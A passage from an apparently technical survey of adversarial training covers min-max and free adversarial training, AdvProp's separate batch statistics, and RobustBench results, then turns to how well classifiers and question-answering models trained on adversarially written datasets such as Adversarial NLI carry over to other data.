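Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted, that no alteration within the budget should fool the network, and derived the training procedure from it. Their objective is

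minimise, over the network's parameters, the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where the maximum covers all alterations δ within the budget. This min-max objective has an inner problem, which is to find the worst alteration of each image, and an outer one, which is to find parameters that make the loss on those alterations small. In practice the program runs projected gradient descent on every image in a batch, discards the originals and takes an ordinary training step on the results.

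The min-max loss resembles the mixed loss at a = 0, and the two are the same with the one-step attack. In practice, min-max training differs by using a stronger attack and having no term for unaltered images. A low min-max loss still limits the loss on the originals, because "no change" is one of the allowed alterations. The network must classify the original and every allowed alteration of it correctly, which is a harder task, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls.

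The stronger attack is expensive. Seven attack steps need seven gradient computations before the one that updates the parameters, so each training step costs about eight times as much. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed most of this cost by using each computation twice. When a program works backwards through a network to find the parameter gradient, it can obtain the input gradient in the same pass at almost no extra cost. Their method has three steps:

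1. Run a batch of altered images through the network and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Use the parameter gradient to lower the loss, and the input gradient to change the alterations so that they raise it, clipping them to the budget.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch, starting from the alterations left over from the last one.

The program makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total number of training steps stays the same. It starts each new batch from alterations computed for other pictures. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, traces this idea to the discovery of universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images.

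Free adversarial training follows the min-max objective, since its loss uses only altered images. It solves the inner problem only roughly, because each alteration relies on a gradient from before the latest parameter update. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where training with m = 8 took 785 minutes instead of 5,418 for the seven-step method, and robust accuracy was 46.8% against 45.8%. On ImageNet, the faster training gave lower robust accuracy. With a budget of 4 levels, free training reached 31.8% in 3,016 minutes, while even training against a two-step attack reached 36.3% in 10,435 minutes.

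"Free" means that the method takes no more computation than ordinary training of the same length. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that it still needed over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes. Researchers still use the method, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train its robust models.

### Adding hard natural examples

No program can compute a new hard natural example at every training step, so developers collect a set in advance and pool it with the original data. The average loss over the pool is the mixed loss, with a equal to the original data's share of the pool. SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary datasets for natural language inference, have about 943,000 training examples in total. Adding the 162,865 from Adversarial NLI gives a = 0.85. Many developers never choose a themselves, so it depends on how much data of each kind they have.

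A fixed set of adversarial examples also goes out of date, because the examples no longer target the model's weaknesses once it has learned to answer them. Training in rounds, the procedure used to build Adversarial NLI, addresses this. After each round of writing, the developers train a new model on all the old data plus the new examples, and the writers try to fool that model in the next round.

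Nie and colleagues kept the ordinary datasets in the training pool throughout their three rounds. With equal amounts of data, training on examples confirmed to have fooled the model produced much better models than training on writers' failed attempts to fool it, especially in the later rounds.

Three rounds are too few to show the procedure's long-term effects. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds of about a day each. To make this practical, they used only ten passages of text, and crowdworkers wrote 550 statements about them per round. One group of workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. A second group tried to fool the original model, which was never retrained, and a third wrote without any model. The share of statements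 that fooled the retrained model fell over time, while the original model remained about as easy to fool.

Wallace and colleagues then trained models on each group's statements and tested them on nearly 1,000 new ones that experts had written without a model. For the first four rounds, training on statements written without a model gave the best results. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on statements written without a model. The model trained on statements written to fool the unchanged model scored in between. The slow start is consistent with an earlier randomized study, in which one round of adversarial writing helped only on adversarial tests. However, the expert statements were about the same ten passages as the training statements, so the experiment does not show how well the gains carry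 over to new texts.

### Why the original data stays in

When a model trains only on the examples it gets wrong (a = 0), nothing in the loss keeps it to its earlier answers on ordinary inputs. The hard examples may also contain patterns that conflict with those answers.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, continued training existing models on small sets of difficult examples. One set came from the reading test in which Jia and Liang had added a misleading sentence to each passage. After training on 400 of these examples, the BiDAF model recovered more than 60% of the performance it had lost on the altered passages, but its performance on ordinary passages fell by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could improve by ignoring the end of every passage, which would make it miss answers that appear there.

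Another set was meant to test reasoning with numbers. In 35% of its examples, the statement contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to label over 80% of the set correctly. Models trained on the set learned it quickly and became substantially worse at the original task. Every example in a third set had the label "contradiction", so a model could master it by always giving that answer.

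This damage doesn't always occur. One model recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy after training on just 100 examples from a set that added the words "and true is true" to each statement, and it remained good at the original task. All these sets came from simple rules, which makes such giveaways likely. People who write freely produce more varied examples, but a model trained on those alone also does worse on ordinary ones. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on Adversarial NLI, it scored 83.5% on SNLI, compared with 92.6% when they included the ordinary data.

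The smaller amount of data could explain part of that gap. A further comparison kept the total fixed and replaced about a sixth of the ordinary examples with adversarial ones. Accuracy on SNLI was 93.3%, against 93.2% without the replacement, while accuracy on the first-round adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3%. In this case, mixing gave most of the benefit of the hard examples without reducing accuracy on the original task.

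### Separate statistics for the two sources

Mixing often made image models less accurate on unaltered images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, giving original and altered images equal weight. Accuracy on unaltered images fell for all four, by between 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. They suspected that a component called batch normalisation was the cause.

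A network computes its answer in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. If the typical size of these numbers keeps shifting during training, the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, addressed this by rescaling each number according to the batch it belongs to:

output = γ × (z − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

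Here z is the number for one image, and the mean and standard deviation are computed from the same number across all images in the batch. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. After training, it uses fixed averages instead of the batch's own statistics, so the result for one image no longer depends on the others.

The method assumes that all images in a batch come from the same distribution. Suppose z is 1 and 3 for two original images and 5 and 7 for two altered ones. Among the originals alone, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the image with z = 3 gets a value of +1 before the scale and shift. The combined batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, which describe neither group well, and the same image gets −0.45.

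Xie and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, a main set for original images and an auxiliary set for altered ones, and used the same remaining layers for both. Their method, AdvProp, creates an altered batch from each batch of originals by attacking the network through the auxiliary layers. It then runs each batch through its own set, adds the two losses and updates the network. Developers discard the auxiliary layers after training. These layers added only 0.5% to the number of parameters in the largest network of the main experiments.

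With separate layers, the same four ResNets gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points over ordinary training. The separate layers probably caused the reversal, since plain mixing had used the same attack on the same networks. Xie and colleagues ran another test that supports this, classifying unaltered images with the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest network of the newer EfficientNet family and by 1.9 points in the much larger EfficientNet-B7. The two kinds of image therefore produce different statistics, though the difference is smaller in large networks.

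This may be why plain mixing already helped EfficientNet-B7. Xie and colleagues also used weaker attacks than Kurakin and colleagues had, with a budget of 4 brightness levels instead of up to 16. The results for this network were:

| EfficientNet-B7 | Ordinary training | Plain mixing | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet accuracy** | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| **ImageNet-A accuracy** (hard natural photographs) | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
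| **Stylized-ImageNet accuracy** (altered textures, same shapes) | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| **ImageNet-C error score** (corrupted images, lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

Separate statistics added only 0.1 points over plain mixing on ImageNet itself, but they helped far more on the harder variants. AdvProp trains on constructed examples, yet it also improved results on ImageNet-A, which consists of hard natural ones. That gain depended on the size of the network. EfficientNet-B7 gained 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, while the smaller B3 gained 0.1. A still larger network, B8, reached 85.5% on ImageNet with AdvProp, the best result at the time for a model trained without extra images.

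AdvProp is slow because it needs seven gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. A five-step attack takes five, and the two batches take one each. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the method lost much of its accuracy when its training was limited to the ordinary amount of computation, and proposes a faster version. Splitting the batch statistics also only works in networks that use batch normalisation. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, usually normalise each example separately, so they have no batch statistics to split.

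Unlike plain mixing, AdvProp takes into account whether an image is original or altered. It doesn't use information about which original an altered image came from, even though both are in memory at the same training step. Shuffling the altered batch while keeping each image with its label would not change the total loss or the update. Teney and colleagues argue that ignoring these pairs "destroys valuable information".

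## What does training on constructed examples improve?

Training on constructed examples greatly raises accuracy against the kind of attack used in training. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered examples, and it has mostly failed to help with hard natural examples.

### Gains since 2017

Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

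| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best leaderboard entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top leaderboard entry, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last row comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Like the makers of the top leaderboard entry, they added synthetic images to the training data, in their case from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. In one experiment they varied the share of synthetic images while training a smaller version of their network. With only the original photographs, it reached 56.85% robust and 77.16% clean accuracy. When nine out of ten images were synthetic, it reached 73.77% and 94.40%. (These robust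 figures come from a 40-step attack, which is easier to resist than AutoAttack.)

Such results take a lot of computation, even though the classifier's images are only 32 pixels wide. The largest network trained for 10,000 epochs, with a ten-step attack for every update. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, the reported speed implies that training took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

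Robust accuracy may never reach 100% on this test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

A robust accuracy figure also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Four defences on the leaderboard score below 2% under AutoAttack, although their inventors had published them as improvements. Another scored 18.50% until a different combination of attacks reduced its score to 7.40%. One entry's AutoAttack score of 75.28% is higher than that of Wu and colleagues' network, but it falls to 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the entry's unusual design.

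The gains are smaller on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, Wu and colleagues reached 44.07% robust accuracy at the same budget, with 82.45% clean accuracy.

### Attacks of another kind

The 8/255 budget limits each colour value separately. Another common budget limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

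length = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If the length of a change may not exceed 0.5, an attacker can change one value by 0.5, about 16 times what the 8/255 budget allows. But the attacker cannot change every value by 8/255, because that change would have a length of 1.74. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so training a network against one leaves out some of the changes allowed by the other.

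*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that attacks ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models under three kinds of budget, although the leaderboard ranks them under only one. It concludes that the wider test exposes worst-case failures that testing under one budget misses. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) cites earlier work in which robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to rotated or shifted images.

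Training against a many-step attack addresses the weakness that Kurakin and colleagues found in their ImageNet network, but it does not protect against alterations outside the perturbation budget.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the new model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the missing comparisons for models on RobustBench. The last column below includes only models for which he found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

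| Test and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30 models) |

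These gaps are rough estimates. The ordinary models came from other projects with their own training recipes, and many of the robust models were trained on extra data. Extra data usually helps clean accuracy, so robust training could reduce it by more than the table shows. Only two robust models in the collection beat the ordinary model with the same or a closely related architecture, both by 0.4 points.

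Robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they once did. Wu and colleagues' network, the most robust, scores 95.76% on these images, but it still makes more than eight times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.50%. It scores higher than the leaderboard's ordinary model, at 94.78%, but that model is old. A developer who does not expect attacks would lose a good deal of accuracy by using the robust network.

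### Why robustness can cost accuracy

One explanation is that ordinary classifiers get part of their accuracy from many weak cues that an attacker can reverse. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that such cues can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in an artificial task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1.

Each input has one strong cue and d weak ones. The strong cue, x₁, equals the correct label y 95% of the time and the wrong label otherwise. Each weak cue is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.04. A single weak cue is then almost useless, because its mean is tiny compared with its standard deviation.

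Averaging 10,000 such cues keeps the mean at 0.04y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is now four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.997% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak cues and largely ignore the strong one.

Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.08. Moving all the weak cues towards the wrong label shifts their average from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.997% of the time. The strong cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.92 at worst, so a classifier that uses only this cue scores 95% with or without the attack.

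Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two kinds of cue to get both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong cue points to the wrong label while the weak cues point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak cues in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. But an attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak cues. The classifier cannot tell these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it again follows the weak cues at least four-fifths of the time and is now wrong when it does. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%.

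In general, if p is the reliability of the strong cue and e is the error rate on unaltered inputs,

robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can have up to 95%. They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, ordinary training gives above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

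More data would not help in this task, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the distribution itself. Photographs may be different, since people seem to classify everyday pictures both accurately and robustly, which no classifier can do in this task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a slightly different artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust.

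Experiments with real images suggest that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. They suggest that the altered images then work like ordinary data augmentation, which adds varied copies of training images. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Keeping unaltered images in each batch, as in mixing, did not prevent this.

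This is compatible with the result from Wu and colleagues, in which clean accuracy rose by 17 points with more synthetic images. They compared adversarially trained networks with one another, while Tsipras and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary ones, which also improve with more data. Adversarial training needs a great deal of data to reach its best clean accuracy, which may still be below what ordinary training achieves.

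### Patterns that people cannot see

The weak cues in the artificial task are invented, so Ilyas and colleagues looked for similar cues in photographs. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make. A useful but non-robust feature helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter it to make the network misclassify them.

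Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog and would call the label a mistake.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

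The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the alterations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real cats and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

With randomly chosen labels, a little visible information about the new class might still have leaked into the altered images. So Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version, in which every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible features would then learn the wrong answers and do worse than guessing. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version.

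Ordinary photographs therefore contain patterns that people do not notice but that do predict the label. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for relying on them. The min-max objective, however, computes the loss after an attacker has reversed these patterns, so relying on them raises the loss. Adversarial training removes this reliance, but the network also loses some real information about the label, which would account for at least part of the drop in clean accuracy. These patterns also explain why one altered image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns.

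Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept mainly the features it relied on, then applied ordinary training to those images. The resulting network had some robustness, which suggested that cleaning the data could replace adversarial training, though it seems to be a poor replacement. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

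Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples do not use such features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and tested them on each altered image. If the copies' answers changed about as much as they would for a real image of the other class, the alteration had used a feature of the data. If their answers hardly changed, the alteration had exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

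Bugs are easy to disrupt. When the experimenters applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to fool other copies of the network, the attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them, compared with only 4.5% of examples from a standard attack. Adversarial training gave strong protection against bugs. It also made features harder to manipulate, but with a perturbation budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, attackers still succeeded mostly by manipulating features.

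### Does this help with hard natural examples?

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 hard natural images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of them correctly and an adversarially trained model 1.68%, a difference of about 37 images. A benefit might have been expected because a network that ignores patterns invisible to people could rely more on what people see.

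The drop itself means little, because the images were chosen to fool ResNet-50 and its score could hardly fall much further. The lack of a gain matters more, since other changes did raise the score. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reached 7.3%, and training first on about ten times as much labelled data reached 11.41%. Changes to the network's design helped even more. Among methods that use constructed examples, the notable exception to this lack of a gain is AdvProp, which keeps separate batch statistics for altered images.

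The definition of a robust feature suggests why the gain does not carry over. An attacker limited to small changes cannot remove a green pasture or a hummingbird feeder from an image. The pasture still predicts "cow" after any allowed change, so it is a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Adversarial training discourages a network from using cues that are easy to alter, and a misleading background is not easy to alter. A network that no longer uses cues invisible to people might even rely on the pasture more.

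Gulshad and colleagues made a broader comparison, with five image collections and six changes that could plausibly occur in a photograph: elastic distortion, wave-like distortion, a dark circle covering part of the picture, noise, blur and faded colours. To compare the changes fairly with an adversarial attack, they set the strength of each to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. They then trained networks on a mixture of unaltered images and one kind of altered image.

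Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five collections. It also made the networks worse at handling the natural-looking changes, in some cases doubling the 10-point loss. Training on natural-looking changes mostly preserved clean accuracy and also helped against the adversarial attack. On photographs of birds and cars, it recovered the whole loss. Elastic distortion, wave distortion and covered areas gave the best results overall.

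The help against attacks is less impressive because the attack was very mild. It lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points, while the leaderboard's attacks lower it to 0%. Gulshad and colleagues also note that an earlier study found adversarial training neither helpful nor harmful for natural-looking changes. These tests are only partly about hard natural examples, since a blurred photo of a bird is still an altered photo.

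By contrast, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that adversarial training helped networks classify soundscape recordings that differed from their training data. The average gain tended to be larger when the recordings differed more from the training data. This trend is based on only seven test sets, but they contain real recordings rather than artificially altered ones.

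These findings need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues argue that altered examples can be useful data augmentation when a good model should ignore the alterations anyway. Small changes throughout a recording may resemble the background noise that differs between soundscapes, whereas many ImageNet-A photographs are hard because of cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints, which small changes to pixel values do not resemble. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, a developer would want to know how the new inputs will differ from the old ones before choosing adversarial training.

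### Attacking images that are already hard

Adversarial training alters all the images in an ordinary training set, including the hard ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that fitting these altered hard images lowers robust accuracy on new data.

They studied a known problem in which, late in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. To find the cause, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all of training. Among the airplane images, the easiest look much alike, while the hardest are varied and atypical, and a few of the hardest are ambiguous or mislabeled.

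They then trained networks on 10,000 images at a time, with an attack budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test set declined during training on randomly chosen images, but not on the easiest ones. With the hardest images, the network never did much better on the test set than a trivial classifier, even after longer training or with other optimisation methods. Training on hard images without any attack still produced a usable classifier, so the damage came from the combination of hard images and a strong attack.

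An example in which each input is a single number shows how this can happen. Suppose an input of 0.50 is labeled "cat" and a hard one at 0.57 is labeled "dog". Without an attack, the network can change its answer gradually over the gap of 0.07. If an attack can shift each input by up to 0.03, the network must answer "cat" up to 0.53 and "dog" from 0.54, so the gap shrinks to 0.01. The network has to become very sensitive within that gap, and a small shift can change its answer on new inputs nearby.

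Liu and colleagues estimated this sensitivity with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. At a budget of 2/255, the bound was 12 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, and at 8/255 it was 39 times as high. Such bounds can be far above the true value, but the pattern agrees with the researchers' proof that, for a simple linear model, harder training examples lead to more errors under attack and a larger budget widens the gap.

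Giving the hard images less influence works better than deleting them. Adding harder images to the easy ones still improved the result, provided that training stopped before the decline began. In a fast version of adversarial training, Liu and colleagues weighted each altered image by the probability that the network gave to its correct label, which raised robust accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing the fixed labels with a blend of the label and the network's own earlier answers raised it to 51.17%. An earlier method instead gave more weight to images whose predicted label an attack could change quickly, but other researchers later broke it with an attack designed for it.

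Hard natural examples are selected because they are the images nearest to a network's mistakes, and some have doubtful labels. Combining the two kinds of adversarial example by making worst-case changes to these images within a large perturbation budget would probably add to the overfitting, unless the developer also gave them less weight or stopped training early.

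## What does training on hard natural examples improve?

Training on hard natural examples usually makes a model better at other examples that people wrote to fool models. It does not reliably help with ordinary inputs from new sources. In the best-controlled experiment, models trained on such examples mostly did worse on these inputs than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

### A randomized comparison

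An adversarial dataset usually differs from an ordinary one in its writers, texts and size, as well as in whether the writers tried to fool a model, so simply comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) therefore randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a language model of the same period), and the third wrote without a model.

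All three groups saw the same passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Writers who faced a model earned another 15 cents for every question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

The training sets were matched passage by passage. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set ("fooling questions"). Two picked at random from the same group's questions about the passage, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into the second ("random attempts"), and two picked at random from the group without a model went into the third ("ordinary questions"). The three sets therefore covered the same passages and had about 11,300 questions each. Kaushik and colleagues built three more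 sets the same way for ELECTRA.

They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, with ten runs per combination of model and set. They also repeated the training with each set mixed into the original data, 23,100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The scores below are exact-match accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the correct one.

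Fooling questions clearly helped RoBERTa with the questions from *Beat the AI*, which other people had written to fool three different models:

| RoBERTa's accuracy on questions written to fool | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on fooling questions | Original data plus ordinary questions | Original data plus fooling questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoBERTa** | 12.8% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 25.2% |
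| **BERT** | 20.0% | 30.2% | 26.6% | 35.9% |
| **BiDAF** | 40.0% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 49.6% |

With mixing, the gains over training on ordinary questions were 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points on the three tests. The other two models benefited less. BERT trained only on questions written to fool models gained at most two points on the first two tests and lost five on the third. ELECTRA's advantage was no longer significant after mixing.

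The results were different on twelve other question-answering datasets, which cover subjects such as news, biomedicine, trivia and school textbooks. BERT did worse on all twelve after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was 23.5% against 35.1% on the biomedical questions and 22.7% against 32.0% on the news questions. RoBERTa did worse on eleven of the twelve. Averaged over all twelve datasets, the differences from ordinary questions were:

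| Model and training | Fooling questions | Random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT, new questions only** | −9.8 points | −3.0 points |
| **BERT, mixed with the original data** | −6.1 points | −1.8 points |
| **RoBERTa, new questions only** | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| **RoBERTa, mixed with the original data** | −5.5 points | −0.7 points |

Mixing reduced the loss but did not remove it. It worked much better on the original task, Natural Questions, where BERT's accuracy was 34.5% after training on fooling questions alone, 72.2% after mixing, and 73.3% after training on the original data alone. The adversarial writing only partly explains the 34.5%, since BERT reached only 48.6% after training on ordinary questions that crowdworkers also wrote.

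Adding fooling questions to the original data raised BERT's accuracy on ten of the twelve outside datasets, though adding ordinary questions raised it more on most of them. RoBERTa did much better on these datasets to begin with. Adding fooling questions lowered its accuracy on ten of the twelve, while adding ordinary questions raised it on eight.

### Why the fooling questions did worse

Writers who are paid to fool a model have a reason to avoid the kinds of question it answers well. Kaushik and colleagues built three validation sets with BERT, each with 1,130 questions: ordinary questions, a random sample of attempts to fool the model, and questions that did fool it. Across the three sets, in that order, questions beginning with "when" fall from 148 to 103 to 50, and questions beginning with "what" rise from 416 to 492 to 587.

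Because the writers were assigned at random, these counts separate two effects. The drop from 148 to 103 reflects how people write when they face a model, and the further drop to 50 comes from keeping only the questions that fooled it. A model trained on those questions is therefore trained on about a third as many "when" questions as it would be with the ordinary set, and does not learn how common they are elsewhere.

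DROP, the one dataset on which RoBERTa improved, fits this account. It is an adversarial dataset, and many of its questions require reasoning with numbers. RoBERTa's accuracy on it was 34.1% after training on fooling questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. In samples of 100 questions, Kaushik and colleagues found 11 that required numerical reasoning among the questions that fooled BERT, 18 among the random attempts and 7 among the ordinary questions. A few writers asked puzzles about the passage itself, such as which number in it is one digit less than the largest, although the instructions forbade this.

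Wrong answers in the training data may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and selecting the ones that a model got wrong concentrates any labelling errors. This could help explain why random attempts were better training data than fooling questions. Nie and colleagues found the reverse for Adversarial NLI, where other people had confirmed every fooling example. Kaushik and colleagues did not measure how much label errors affected their results.

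### Results from Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI has the strongest early evidence in favour of training on such examples. Each statement has one of three labels, so guessing gives about 33%. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained on ordinary data with RoBERTa trained on the same data plus their three rounds of adversarial examples:

| Test | Ordinary data | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
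| **Adversarial NLI, round 1** | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| **Adversarial NLI, round 2** | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| **Adversarial NLI, round 3** | 22.4% | 44.4% |
| **SNLI (ordinary)** | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| **MNLI (ordinary)** | 90.6% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa thus improved on the adversarial tests while losing almost no accuracy on the ordinary ones. BERT lost slightly more, with its accuracy on MNLI falling from 86.7% to 85.6% after all three rounds. The gains did not depend much on learning particular writers' habits. On test examples by writers who had contributed no training data, RoBERTa scored 49.7%, against 53.7% on the full adversarial test.

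The gains on the later rounds may still overstate how much the model improved at comparing a statement with a text. Nie and colleagues also trained and tested a version of RoBERTa that was given only the statements. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, within three points of the version that was also given the texts. Without the adversarial training data, the statement-only version scored about 30% on both rounds. Much of the improvement could therefore come from patterns in how people phrase true and false statements. Nie and colleagues concluded that the tests were too hard for the models of the time, but argued that the training data was sound, because a model trained on the adversarial examples alone reached about 86% on MNLI.

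Stress tests that each target one weakness show more clearly what the model learned. Adding the adversarial examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on statements with antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. It changed the scores for negation, misleading word overlap and spelling errors by half a point or less. Of the examples that an expert examined, 38% in the first round and 32% in the second involved numerical or quantitative reasoning. As with DROP, the largest gain was in a skill that the writers had often targeted.

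### After twenty rounds

Wallace and colleagues tested the models from their twenty-round experiment on statements that experts had written without a model. The model trained on statements written to fool a regularly retrained model answered 84.4% correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on statements written without a model to fool, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

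The best-performing model was trained on less data. Its training set had 6,911 statements left after other workers checked the labels, compared with 7,684 in the set written without a model. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged the adversarial statements better value because a small number of them helped as much as many ordinary ones.

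The adversarial statements may have been more useful because they were longer and more varied, and had fewer clues to their labels. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for the statements written without a model. In samples of equal size, they contained about 25,600 different pairs of adjacent words, compared with 23,300, and were less similar to one another. A classifier that saw only the statements, without the passages, guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly in the adversarial set and 75.4% in the other set.

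The adversarial statements also helped a model that wasn't used to collect them. ALBERT, a newer language model, scored 69.1% on the expert test before training on any of the new statements. It scored 83.1% after training on the statements written without a model, and 85.8% after training on those written against the retrained opponent. So the adversarial statements didn't only target weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, although their advantage over the statements written without a model was smaller for ALBERT than for RoBERTa.

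These gains did not carry over to other texts. Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a test of whether a model relies on shared words. All the models scored about as well as the starting model, whichever statements they had trained on.

### Can both results be right?

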